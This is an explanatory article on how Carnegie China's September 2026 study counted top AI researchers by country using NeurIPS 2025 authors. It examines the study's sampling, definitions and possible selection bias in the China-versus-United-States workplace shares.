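# How Carnegie China's September 2026 study sampled and counted top AI researchers

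## What the study is and what it reported

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* counts leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers by country. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China published it on 23 September 2026. They started with people whose papers were accepted at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large yearly machine learning conference, and established where a portion of them had studied and where they now worked. The study uses "top researcher" to mean only someone who wrote a paper that NeurIPS accepted. It reported that 41% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the figures were 27% for China and 46% for the United States.

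Carnegie China is the East Asian research centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. It is based in Singapore, and Ma is its director, according to the speaker's biography for *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Ma's talk to the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR).

Ma and Yang took their method from MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in the United States. In May 2019, MacroPolo (2019) published a breakdown of the papers at NeurIPS 2018 by the authors' country of origin, the country where they attended graduate school, and the place where they currently studied or worked. It then published two editions of its Global AI Talent Tracker, covering the 2019 and 2022 conferences. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China published the next edition under the label "AI Talent v3.0".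 Because this edition uses the same conference and method, its results can be compared with those from 2022.

Ma and Yang base their case for counting researchers on a division of AI into five layers (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications), which they take from Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They argue that at the models layer the contest between the United States and China is essentially a contest for researchers, and that talent is "a quantifiable input". The argument covers only that layer, and even there it is partly an assumption, since building a model also takes chips and money, which a count of researchers doesn't measure.

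### Conference papers as a way of counting researchers

Machine learning researchers publish largely at conferences, rather than in journals as in many other sciences. A group of researchers submits a paper setting out a method, an experiment or a proof some months before the meeting. NeurIPS takes submissions through OpenReview, a website where authors also list their own career histories. For peer review, the organisers send each paper to several other researchers in the field, who do not see the authors' names. These reviewers score the paper and write criticisms, the authors reply, and more senior researchers weigh the scores, criticisms and replies and recommend acceptance or rejection. Researchers whose papers are accepted then present them at the conference. The December 2025 meeting took place in San Diego, with satellite sites in Mexico City, Copenhagen and elsewhere, according to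 *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025).

Most papers have several authors. Ma and Yang report 5,823 accepted papers and 25,677 authors for 2025, or about 4.4 authors per paper. The first author is usually whoever did most of the work, often a doctoral student, and the last is usually a senior researcher who supervised it. The Carnegie study counts people drawn from the full list of authors, so one paper with authors in Beijing and Boston can add to both countries' totals.

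The study counts researchers through conference papers because nobody keeps a census of them. Companies rarely publish lists of their research staff, job titles differ between employers, and official statistics seldom separate AI research from the rest of computing. A conference programme is public and dated, and it lists authors who have all passed through the same review process, whichever country they live in. MacroPolo argued in 2019 that data on published research could give the public debate about the flow of AI talent a firmer factual basis. Ma and Yang add that NeurIPS authors are the people most likely to advance the technology (they borrow the phrase "Navy Seals" for them) and that the series is the only continuous study of elite AI talent over the past six years. The method misses anyone who did not publish at NeurIPS that year, including people whose employers keep their work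 secret.

### The procedure

The count has four steps.

1. Choose the conference. Ma and Yang kept to NeurIPS, as MacroPolo had.
2. Trace a share of its authors. The study covers 10,280 people, 40% of the total. They are the authors whose undergraduate and graduate histories are both known, according to 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper's version of a report by the Yonhap news agency. The previous edition had relied on a much smaller random sample.
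3. Record three career points for each person: first degree, graduate study, and current employer or university. The histories came from OpenReview, where researchers enter them themselves, and AI coding tools helped to process them, with people checking the results, as Stan (2026) reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.
4. Compute shares and flows. The share of first degrees from each country gives the "origin" figures, and the share of current workplaces gives the "work" figures. Setting one against the other for each person shows who has crossed a border.

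The career of the computer scientist Kaiming He shows how the scheme sorts people. Ma opened a *Washington Post* article with him in November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site Ifeng. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he and his co-authors wrote the paper on deep residual learning that *Nature* ranks as the most cited of this century. He now holds a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Carnegie scheme would classify someone with this career as being of Chinese origin and working in the United States. The years at Microsoft in Beijing would not affect the classification, which is based only on degrees and the current post.

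The study therefore assigns "origin" by the country of a researcher's undergraduate university. A Korean citizen with a bachelor's degree from Peking University would count as Chinese in origin, and a Chinese citizen who went to college in California would count as American.

### The headline figures

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reported the shares of top AI researchers by where they work to one decimal place, and 헤럴드경제 did the same for where they earned their first degrees.

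| Share of top researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| First degree from China | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| First degree from the United States | 19.8% | 13.3% |

The 2025 work shares correspond to 4,174 researchers in China, 3,514 in the United States, 706 in Europe, 487 in South Korea, 312 in the United Kingdom (listed separately from Europe), and 271 in Singapore.

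The two leading countries, China and the United States, together had 73.5% of the researchers in 2022 and 74.8% in 2025. The share working elsewhere hardly changed, so nearly all of the shift was between those two countries.

The American share can fall even while the number of researchers in the United States rises, because each edition of the study samples a new set of authors from a new conference, and NeurIPS has grown in popularity between editions. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, instead tracked 100 Chinese researchers at American organisations who had papers at NeurIPS 2019. When he looked them up again in 2025, KrASIA reported, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere. If most newcomers to the conference work in China, China's share rises even when few researchers already established in America leave.

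Ma and Yang offer two likely reasons why 69% of graduates of Chinese universities now stay in China, up from 57% in 2022. Jobs in the Chinese AI industry have become easier to find, and tighter visa rules have made it harder to get into the United States, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. Ma has also pointed to pay, and The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) quotes him as calling salaries at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI "pretty comparable" to those in Silicon Valley. These explanations are plausible, but the count can't confirm them because it records only where researchers were at three points in their careers, not why they moved or stayed.

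The visa restriction that Ma and Yang cite dates from June 2020, early enough to have affected people who published in 2025. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) cautions that more recent American visa limits and cuts to research funding may not show in the data yet, because many of the researchers chose where to study or work years ago.

### Education, workplace and leadership in AI

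As some of these titles suggest, journalists covered the study in two nearly opposite ways. In late September, they reported that China had overtaken the United States. Two weeks later, The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, led with the ratio of 30 Chinese researchers in the United States for every one who had made the opposite journey. IANS, an Indian news agency, covered the story the same way. The ratio is also one of the Carnegie study's headline results, and there it compares people already in place, regardless of when they moved.

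Of the 4,174 researchers working in China, all but 118 earned their first degree there, so China draws very few from abroad. It leads as a workplace because it trains so many researchers and keeps more of them than it used to.

The Information's headline, "China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent", could refer to education, jobs or the state of the technology. The New York Times had used a similar headline, *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*, for a report on MacroPolo's previous edition. The metric in that case was education. China was producing almost half of the top researchers, but far more of them still worked in the United States. A reader who saw both headlines could reasonably have thought The Information was reporting the same finding again.

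The study found that 57% of the researchers it traced took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. NCUSCR describes this as more than half of the world's top AI researchers coming from China, which is fair if "coming from" refers to a university. IANS goes too far in describing "foreign-born scientists" as a source of American strength, because where people took their first degree doesn't establish where they were born.

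The workplace figure is lower, at 41%, because many of those graduates left. About 1,250 of them work in the United States, where they make up roughly 36% of the researchers in the count. "Work" is a loose term here, because MacroPolo's original category included places where authors study as well as where they hold jobs, and the Carnegie study follows the same method. The News International's statement that China "employed" 41% of leading researchers is therefore more specific than the data support.

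The count does not measure which country leads in AI. Ma and Yang describe a pattern in which an American laboratory releases the most advanced model and a Chinese one soon follows with an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. They rightly see no conflict between that pattern and their figures. Still, people often infer leadership from talent, and they were doing so before the study came out. In July 2026 two charts circulated on the Chinese internet, one showing China as the main workplace of top AI researchers in 2025 and the other giving MacroPolo's earlier figures on education. Many people concluded that Chinese AI had overtaken American AI in every area. Xi Chunying responded in *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* ("Has Chinese AI Really Surpassed America's?", 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Xi accepted the trend in both charts but rejected the conclusion,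 arguing that the United States remained strong in original research, advanced chips and capital, and in attracting people whom China had trained.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) had made a similar point about the United States in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describing an enduring American strength in AI that rests on Chinese talent. *The Economist* found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网. Researchers like these raise China's share of top researchers by first degree and America's share by workplace. In *The Washington Post*, Ma advised Washington to revoke the 2020 order that keeps out some Chinese graduate students, because American progress at the frontier depends so heavily on them.

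## Who counts as a top researcher

The Carnegie Endowment study treats anyone with at least one paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 as a top researcher, regardless of citations, seniority, earlier work or position in the author list. A doctoral student who ran a paper's experiments, the professor who supervised them and somebody with six accepted papers each count as one researcher.

Author lists vary in length, so some papers add far more people to the count than others. Of the four best paper award winners listed in the NeurIPS (2025) conference fact sheet, one on the design of large language models has 13 authors, and one on the theory behind image generators has four. Both won the same award, but the first adds three times as many top researchers. Some other counts avoid this by including only first authors.

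### The choice of NeurIPS

Ma and Yang say they used only this conference to allow comparison over time, maintain continuity with MacroPolo's data and focus on elite researchers. Only the third reason concerns the people being counted. The first two are good reasons to keep using the same conference, but they would apply to any conference MacroPolo had started with.

Ma and Yang say that the field still regards NeurIPS authors as elite even though the conference has grown. They add that these authors work on a broad range of technical problems, from making models more capable to making them smaller and cheaper to run. In *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), MacroPolo similarly justified studying this group by saying that its members could open up new areas of research and apply AI to very complex practical problems. This is a reasonable judgement about the group as a whole, but MacroPolo did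 not test it by checking who later made the breakthroughs.

Relying on one conference in one year can also give odd results for individuals. Kaiming He and his co-authors presented their landmark paper on deep residual learning at a computer vision conference in 2016, so a NeurIPS count would have left it out. The same rule applied to NeurIPS 2015 would have included He for a paper on finding objects in images, which won the conference's Test of Time award in 2025, but most researchers don't have a second landmark paper.

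### Where "top 20%" came from

MacroPolo described the 2019 authors as approximately the top 20% of AI researchers, and its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) kept the label for the 2022 authors. The figure is based on the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) used MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from 2019 to follow up 100 Chinese researchers at American organisations. It also called the sample "top-tier" and cited an acceptance rate of about 20%. Ma and Yang describe their own results as being about "elite" talent, without giving a percentage.

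Dropping the percentage was sensible, because an acceptance rate describes papers, not people. Many researchers submit more than one paper, and most papers have several authors, so the share of researchers who have a paper accepted can differ widely from the share of papers accepted. According to infoproc's *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post that quotes MacroPolo's tracker, 15,920 researchers submitted 6,614 papers in 2019, and about 5,000 of those researchers had a paper accepted. That is roughly 31% of the researchers, compared with 21.6% of the papers.

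To see why, suppose each paper has a chance *p* of acceptance, independent of the others. An author with *n* submissions then has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting at least one accepted. With *p* at 24.5%, the rate for the main part of the 2025 conference, the chances are as follows.

| Papers submitted | Chance of counting as a top researcher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 75% |

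In practice, acceptance decisions are correlated. Strong groups tend to have several papers accepted and weak groups several rejected, so the average chance for someone with three submissions is probably below 57%, though it still rises with each extra paper. The rule therefore favours people who are named on many papers, such as the heads of large university laboratories and members of teams that share authorship widely.

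The 31% is a share only of researchers who submitted to NeurIPS that year. AI researchers who submitted nothing are in neither the top group nor the total, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

### Why the study has 5,823 papers and NeurIPS has 5,290

The study's total of 5,823 accepted papers is higher than the figure in most accounts of the conference. KrASIA, for instance, reported 5,290 papers accepted out of 21,575. The difference almost certainly comes from the conference's tracks, which are separate streams of submissions with their own organisers and criteria. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 5,290 as the number for the main track alone. Two smaller tracks shared the poster sessions with it. One takes datasets and benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. The other takes position papers, which argue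 for a point of view on subjects such as copyright or the environmental impact of training models.

In its first year, the position paper track accepted 40 of 496 papers (NeurIPS, 2025). Subtracting those 40 and the 5,290 main-track papers from 5,823 leaves 493. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives 1,995 submissions to the datasets track but no total for acceptances. If the remaining 493 papers all belong to that track, its acceptance rate was 24.7%. This is very close to the main track's 24.5% and the datasets track's 25.3% in 2024, and the organisers had been trying to bring the two tracks into line. Assigning all 493 papers to the datasets track is an inference, but the similar rates make it very likely to be correct.

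The 2022 total, by contrast, covers only the main track. MacroPolo gave 2,671 papers for that year, and Paper Copilot's *NIPS Statistics*, a table of submissions and acceptances by year, has the same number. NeurIPS's *2022 Fact Sheet* (2022) lists another 163 datasets papers and puts the total for the whole conference at 2,905. A further 69 papers came from a track for work already published in journals, which brings the sum to 2,903, two short of that total. The 2019 figure is unaffected because NeurIPS did not set up the datasets track until 2021.

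| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers, as MacroPolo or Carnegie gave them | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Accepted papers, main track only | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,290 |
| Submissions to the main track | 6,614 | 10,411 | 21,575 |
| Acceptance rate, main track | 21.6% | 25.6% | 24.5% |

On the published totals, the conference grew by 118% between 2022 and 2025. On the main track alone it grew by 98%.

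Including the two smaller tracks is defensible because NeurIPS publishes all three kinds of paper in its proceedings. Their effect on the country shares is probably small, since they supplied about 9% of the papers in 2025. If their authors were ten percentage points more likely to work in China than main-track authors, including them would raise China's overall share by about one point, compared with a reported rise of more than 13 points since 2022.

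The tracks may matter more in later editions, because two changes at NeurIPS would bring in people whom the earlier counts would have left out. NeurIPS (2026) has renamed the datasets track "Evaluations & Datasets" and widened it to cover research on evaluation itself. It also reports that the organisers of the position paper track want to accept a broader range of papers and bring their acceptance rate closer to those of the other tracks.

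### Whether growth lowered the bar

The number of main-track NeurIPS papers grew by a factor of 3.7 between 2019 and 2025, so a NeurIPS author in 2025 may be less select than one in 2019. The acceptance rate changed little, rising four percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and then falling by one. But a quarter of the 21,575 submissions in 2025 is a much larger group than a quarter of the 10,411 in 2022. The larger group is equally select only if the number of strong researchers grew as fast as the number of submissions, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

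The program chairs of NeurIPS 2025 wrote that their decisions were broadly consistent with those of earlier years, and that limited space at the venue had played almost no part. But the main track needed 20,518 reviewers, about twice as many as in 2022, and many of the people supervising them were doing the job for the first time. The chairs said that growth on this scale makes decisions noisier. They also rejected some papers for reasons unrelated to quality, including 11 because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

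Noise of this kind matters a good deal for any one author, but much less for a country's share of several thousand authors if it affects every country about equally. But if China had relatively more researchers just below the old standard than far above it, a lower acceptance standard would raise China's share even though the very best researchers had stayed where they were.

MacroPolo's figures for NeurIPS 2018 show some sign of that pattern. Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite research but about 25% of the work in the wider group. That was seven conferences before the one in the Carnegie study, and China's universities have changed a great deal since, but the gap is still a reason to want separate figures for the very top.

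### The "top 2%" tier

MacroPolo used to publish such figures. Its second tracker had charts for the "most elite" researchers, roughly the top 2%, and described the United States as "far and away the leading destination" for them in 2022.

MacroPolo gave no definition next to those charts, but its earlier work suggests one. In an analysis from when NeurIPS was still abbreviated NIPS, MacroPolo identified the "top 1%" of researchers by papers accepted for oral presentation. Most NeurIPS authors present their work on a poster, and the organisers pick a small number of papers for talks, called orals. The 2022 numbers fit this approach, as NeurIPS had 184 main-track orals that year, or 1.8% of main-track submissions.

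Orals make a poor fixed standard, though, because their number depends on how the organisers arrange the programme. Paper Copilot lists 36 for 2019 and 77 for 2025, or 0.5% and 0.4% of submissions. Selection for orals was much stricter in 2025 than in 2022. Adding the "spotlights", a larger set of papers also chosen by the organisers, would take the 2025 group to about 3.5% of submissions.

The Carnegie study's headline figures and six main takeaways treat NeurIPS authors as a single group, so China's lead as a workplace is a lead among everyone who had a paper accepted. It is an open question whether China also leads among researchers whose papers were rated most highly, but Ma and Yang could answer it by sorting the people they have already traced.

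### People the rule misses

Many people who matter to AI never appear in a conference programme. Engineers who keep thousands of chips running together, or who prepare the data for a large model, may publish nothing. The count can also miss well-known researchers. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist, as KrASIA reported. Someone in his position counts as a top researcher in China only if they have a NeurIPS paper from the year being counted.

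The more serious objection is that the count can miss researchers whose companies keep their work private. If American laboratories hold back more of their research than Chinese ones do, the count understates the number of top researchers in the United States. If American laboratories have become more secretive since 2022, part of the American decline is a change in publishing habits.

The study's ranking of institutions fits this suspicion. In 2022, according to 헤럴드경제, the ten institutions with the most authors included Google in first place, Microsoft in sixth and Meta in seventh. By 2025 Google was the only company left in the top ten, in seventh place. No Chinese company was in the top ten in either year. But companies can fall in such a ranking without publishing less if universities are growing faster, and the universities that moved up were mostly Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek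 are not in the 2025 top ten, but the ranking favors large institutions, so they might be missing even if they published everything.

The ranking also depends on how a study counts people with two jobs. AI World counts every current affiliation on a paper, and in its separate analysis of the same conference, cited by KrASIA, Google came second, behind Tsinghua University. AI World notes that many leading authors hold both a university post and one at a major AI laboratory. A method that assigns each person only one workplace could count some of them as academics and understate how active companies are. This usually wouldn't change the country totals, because a Stanford professor who also works for Google is in the United States either way.

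Evidence on Chinese companies is patchier. Xi Chunying's essay for 虎嗅网 names Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek among the organisations whose influence at leading conferences has clearly grown. A researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the best papers at NeurIPS 2025. DeepSeek names its contributors on its own papers, so outsiders can study its staff without relying on a conference. In *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart (2026) found 80 contributors who had at some time held a post at an American institution. They were the most accomplished group at the company, with an average of 4,108 citations each, and most now work in China.

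Outsiders have had to piece together similar information about American laboratories from whatever becomes public. According to a leaked list mentioned by 凤凰网, half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Such lists help show who works at a company, but not how much of its research goes unpublished.

Among the authors whose careers the study traced, 660 more worked in China than in the United States. Scaled up to all 25,677 authors, the difference is about 1,650 people. Some researchers of NeurIPS standard published nothing there, and American employers would need at least 1,650 more of them than Chinese employers have to erase China's lead. A handful of large companies could plausibly employ 1,650 such researchers, but Chinese companies have some too.

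Ma and Yang defend their study by arguing that a consistent count of one elite group is worth having. That argument works well for universities, where publishing is part of the job, but is weaker for frontier companies, where employers may stop the people most likely to advance the technology from publishing. The study's figures are therefore best read as a count of elite researchers who publish.

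Leaving out authors who prefer other conferences is a smaller concern. One of the main alternatives is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), held in April 2026. Institutions in mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contributions from its top 50 institutions, and Chinese universities took the first four places, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). That figure excludes institutions below the top 50, so it isn't directly comparable with the Carnegie study's 41%, but it suggests that China's strong showing is unlikely to be limited to NeurIPS.

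### The 2026 dispute over sanctioned institutions

The next edition may have to deal with limits on who can submit to NeurIPS, a problem this one escaped. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reports that on 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook for its 2026 conference that ruled out submissions from institutions under American sanctions. Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously applied a narrower ban. The new wording affected the technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, among others.

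Chinese organisations responded within days. Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation for people in those fields, accused the conference of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The association said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and no longer count NeurIPS papers in its evaluations. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott, and Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) described senior researchers resigning in protest.

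NeurIPS reversed the rule on 27 March and apologised. It said the handbook had linked to a government sanctions tool covering far more restrictions than the conference has to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding with its legal team. In April, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported continuing fallout, with Chinese bodies withdrawing travel funding and some Chinese scientists refusing invitations to help oversee the reviewing.

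The dispute did not affect the Carnegie figures for 2025, since researchers had submitted those papers by May of that year. It is not yet clear whether it reduced Chinese submissions to the 2026 conference, due to be held in Sydney in December. The association's decision about evaluations could matter more than the travel money, because if a NeurIPS paper no longer helps researchers' standing at home, they have reason to submit to ICLR or another conference instead.

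A fairly modest drop of 16% in the number of authors working in China would bring China and the United States level, if everything else stayed the same. A larger drop would put the United States back in front, even if no researcher had changed jobs.

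## Which authors were traced and which were not

The Carnegie study's 41% and 34% describe 10,280 people. The study counted 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, so the country figures leave out the other 15,397, or 60%. Whether the percentages also hold for them depends mostly on how the 10,280 came to be included, and much less on the size of the group.

Retellings tend to omit the larger number, and two of them apply results about the traced authors to everyone. In its summary of Ma's *Washington Post* article, 凤凰网 says the research followed 10,280 people with papers at the conference, then gives 41% as the share of the world's top AI researchers who end up working in China. According to the same summary, an October 2026 report in *Nature* applies the study's 69% retention rate to NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees in general.

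### People or places on an author list

The total of 25,677 authors could be a count of different people or of author slots, where a person who wrote five papers fills five slots. The two counts can differ widely. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists one name on 25 papers, another on 24 and a third on 15, and its top eight names together fill 132 slots.

The figure of 25,677 very probably counts people rather than names on papers. The Carnegie Endowment describes its sample as 40% of "the total", which makes sense only if both use the same unit, and the sample consists of people whose careers were traced. 헤럴드경제 also gives the total with the Korean counting word for people. MacroPolo's 2019 figures also suggest a count of people, because 15,920 researchers for 6,614 submissions is only 2.4 per paper, too few for a count of every name on every paper. If 25,677 does count people,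 the average paper in 2025 had more than the 4.4 authors found by dividing that figure by the number of papers, because many people appear on more than one paper.

One of the papers honoured in the NeurIPS fact sheet has two authors called Yang Yue, so counting by name alone would treat them as one person. OpenReview gives each profile its own identifier, which mostly solves that problem, though someone with two profiles could still be counted twice.

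If the 25,677 total turned out to count author slots rather than people, China's lead would be slightly safer. If those slots belonged to only 20,000 people, for example, the study would have traced just over half of them, leaving fewer untraced authors who could overturn the result. The calculations below treat 25,677 as a count of people, which is both the more likely reading and the more cautious one.

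### How 10,280 people came to be traced

Press accounts largely agree on who was included in the sample. Researchers' undergraduate and graduate histories both had to be known, and Stan adds that their current employer had to be known too. By either description, researchers were included because their records were complete, rather than chosen at random. The Carnegie Endowment page is consistent with this, since it calls the previous edition's sample "random" and the new one only "much larger".

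The 4,174 researchers working in China are 40.6% of 10,280, and the 5,903 with a Chinese first degree are 57.4% of the same total, so the study had both a workplace and a first degree for everybody it counted. The percentages must also be unweighted. Survey researchers often give extra weight to groups they have reached less well, but if Ma and Yang had done so, the published percentages would differ from those calculated from the raw counts.

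Oddly, 10,280 is within ten people of exactly 40% of the total. That may be a coincidence, or Ma and Yang may have stopped at a target. A target wouldn't change much, because even a random draw from only the authors with complete histories would leave out the same people.

Nearly every author should have had an OpenReview profile. In its 2025 instructions, NeurIPS required every co-author to create or update one before the full-paper deadline, and allowed no one to join or leave an author list after the earlier abstract deadline. The gaps must therefore come mostly from what people entered in their profiles or from how well the software could process it.

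Many profiles are incomplete because NeurIPS uses them to find conflicts of interest, so that nobody reviews a paper by a close colleague. It tells authors to list their affiliations under "Education & Career History", but an undergraduate degree from 2004 matters far less for a conflict check than the present employer does. An author could therefore give NeurIPS what it needs and still leave out where they first went to university, which is the information the study needed.

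### What the sampling error would be

A sample can be misleading because of sampling error or selection bias. Sampling error is due to chance. If Ma and Yang had drawn 10,280 of the 25,677 names at random, they might have picked slightly too many people who work in China. Selection bias arises when some kinds of people are more likely than others to get into the sample. A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't necessarily reduce selection bias.

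For a true random draw, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) ]

where *p* is the share found in the sample, *n* is the number of people in the sample and *N* is the number in the population. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve: about 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The second fraction is the finite-population correction. It reduces the margin when a sample takes in a large part of the population, and brings it to zero when the sample includes everybody.

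For China's share, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is 0.406 × 0.594 / 10,280, or about 0.0000235. The correction is 15,397 / 25,676, or about 0.60. The square root of their product is 0.00375, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0074. China's share would be 40.6%, give or take 0.7 percentage points, or just under one point without the correction.

China's lead over the United States has a wider margin of error than either country's share, because a sample with too many people in China will tend to have too few in America. Replacing *p*(1 − *p*) in the formula with the sum of the two shares minus the square of their difference gives the margin for the lead. The lead is 6.4 points, give or take 1.3. If the two countries' true shares were equal, chance alone would almost never produce a lead that large.

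These margins would cover the full error only if the draw had been random, and it almost certainly wasn't. The 0.7 points therefore measures only the smaller of the two errors, and quoting it beside the 41% would make that figure look far more exact than it is.

### How unequal tracing could produce the same result

The table shows a hypothetical case in which 9,600 NeurIPS authors worked in China, 9,600 in the United States and 6,477 elsewhere, and authors in China were somewhat more likely to fill in their profiles. It gives the completion rates that would reproduce the study's real counts.

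| Where authors work | All authors (imagined) | Share with complete histories (imagined) | Traced authors (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9,600 | 43.5% | 4,174 |
| United States | 9,600 | 36.6% | 3,514 |
| Elsewhere | 6,477 | 40.0% | 2,592 |

The study traced 19% more authors in China than in the United States. Whatever the total number of authors, China's lead is real only if authors there were less than 19% more likely to be traced than authors in the United States. A difference of seven percentage points in how often people complete an online form would be enough to create the whole lead.

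If the conference had ten times as many authors and completion rates stayed the same, the study would still produce the same false lead, with a margin of error about a third as wide.

### The missing 60%

Among the traced authors, 660 more work in China than in the United States. The two countries would be level if 660 more of the 15,397 untraced authors worked in the United States than in China, a margin equal to 4.3% of the untraced group.

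In percentage points, China's lead among all authors is

0.40 × 6.4 + 0.60 × (China's lead among untraced authors)

and an American lead goes into the brackets as a negative number.

| Among untraced authors | Among all authors |
|---|---|
| China ahead by 6.4 points | China ahead by 6.4 points |
| The two countries level | China ahead by 2.6 points |
| United States ahead by 4.3 points | The two countries level |
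| United States ahead by 10 points | United States ahead by 3.4 points |

Applying the study's percentages to all 25,677 authors assumes the case in the first row, as does scaling the 660 up to a lead of about 1,650 people.

For the two countries to be level, the United States would need a lead of 4.3 points among the untraced authors, compared with China's lead of 6.4 points among the traced ones. That is a sizeable difference of nearly 11 points, but if the share working in other countries is the same in both groups, each country's share would have to differ by only half as much. About 35% of the untraced authors would work in China, compared with 41% of the traced, and about 40% in the United States, compared with 34%.

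Bias in which authors were traced could reverse the ranking without erasing China's rise or the American decline since 2022. If the 2022 figures are correct, China's share of all authors in 2025 would be no higher than the 27.1% reported for 2022 only if at most 18% of untraced authors worked there, less than half the share among traced authors. The American share would have held at 46.4% only if 55% of untraced authors worked in the United States. Nothing known about OpenReview profiles suggests differences that large between traced and untraced authors.

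### Who might leave a history incomplete

Public information about the untraced authors is thin, so most of what follows is inference from how the profiles work.

Doctoral students probably have fairly complete histories, since a second-year student has only two or three entries to make and remembers the dates. NeurIPS also tells authors with no earlier publications that they may leave the papers section blank but should still add their affiliations. If students are easier to trace, countries whose authors are mostly at universities will appear to have a larger share of researchers than they do. China may well be one of them, since five Chinese universities and no Chinese companies are among the study's ten largest institutions.

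An undergraduate with a NeurIPS paper has no graduate history, and neither does an engineer who went straight from a first degree to a job. Taken literally, the rule that both histories must be known would exclude them. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the study treated their graduate history as known or missing. If Chinese laboratories put more undergraduates on their papers than American ones do, excluding undergraduates would instead understate China's share.

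Senior researchers have longer careers to enter in their profiles and less reason to enter them. A professor who opened a profile years ago to review papers may have entered only a university and a job title. Someone with Kaiming He's career would need to have listed the Tsinghua degree as well as the current post. American universities and companies had large machine learning groups well before most Chinese ones did, so the researchers with the longest careers are probably more often in the United States. If so, gaps in their records would understate America's share.

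Authors at companies raise a similar problem, because a conflict check requires only their employer's name and many have no academic web page to copy a history from. The effect would partly cancel out, since the United States has Google, Microsoft and Meta and China has Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On balance it probably lowers the American figure, because companies have historically supplied more of the leading NeurIPS groups in the United States than in China.

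Some people list a doctorate and everything after it but omit their first degree. This matters most for migrants. A Peking University graduate who took a doctorate at Stanford, stayed in California and omitted the first degree would be missing from both China's total for first degrees and America's total for workplaces. An author who took every degree at Tsinghua might be less likely to leave out the first one, since it is at the same university as the rest. If so, this would also make the American workplace share too low, and it would make Chinese graduates look more likely to stay at home than they are. This is a guess about how people fill in forms, and no one has published a check of it.

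Three of these four groups suggest that the study undercounted the United States. These three overlap a good deal, since a senior researcher at Google may belong to all of them, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence.

### What other figures suggest about the bias

A ranking of institutions based on the affiliations printed on papers offers a rough check, because it does not depend on anyone's education history. Google is second in AI World's ranking of this kind but seventh among the traced authors, as one would expect if Google's researchers were harder to trace than people at universities. AI World counts every affiliation, which would also raise Google's rank, so missing histories can't explain the whole difference.

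The rankings differ even on first place. AI World and Paper Copilot (with a count of 859) both rank Tsinghua University first, while the Carnegie study ranks Peking University first and Tsinghua second. Both universities are in Beijing, so this does not affect the country totals. The difference may mean that tracing rates vary between institutions, even within a city, though the three rankings do not count quite the same thing.

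*The Economist*, which used a random sample of papers, found that 51% of NeurIPS 2025 authors had started out in China, according to 凤凰网. Among the authors the Carnegie study traced, the figure was 57.4%. If both used the country of the first degree and *The Economist* was right about the whole conference, the Carnegie study was more likely to trace graduates of Chinese universities than other authors, and about 47% of the authors it missed would have a Chinese first degree.

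One can estimate how this would change the workplace figures. The traced authors fall into two groups by first degree, and the groups work in very different places.

| First degree | Traced authors | Work in China | Work in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5,903 | 68.7% | 21.2% |
| Anywhere else | 4,377 | 2.7% | 51.7% |

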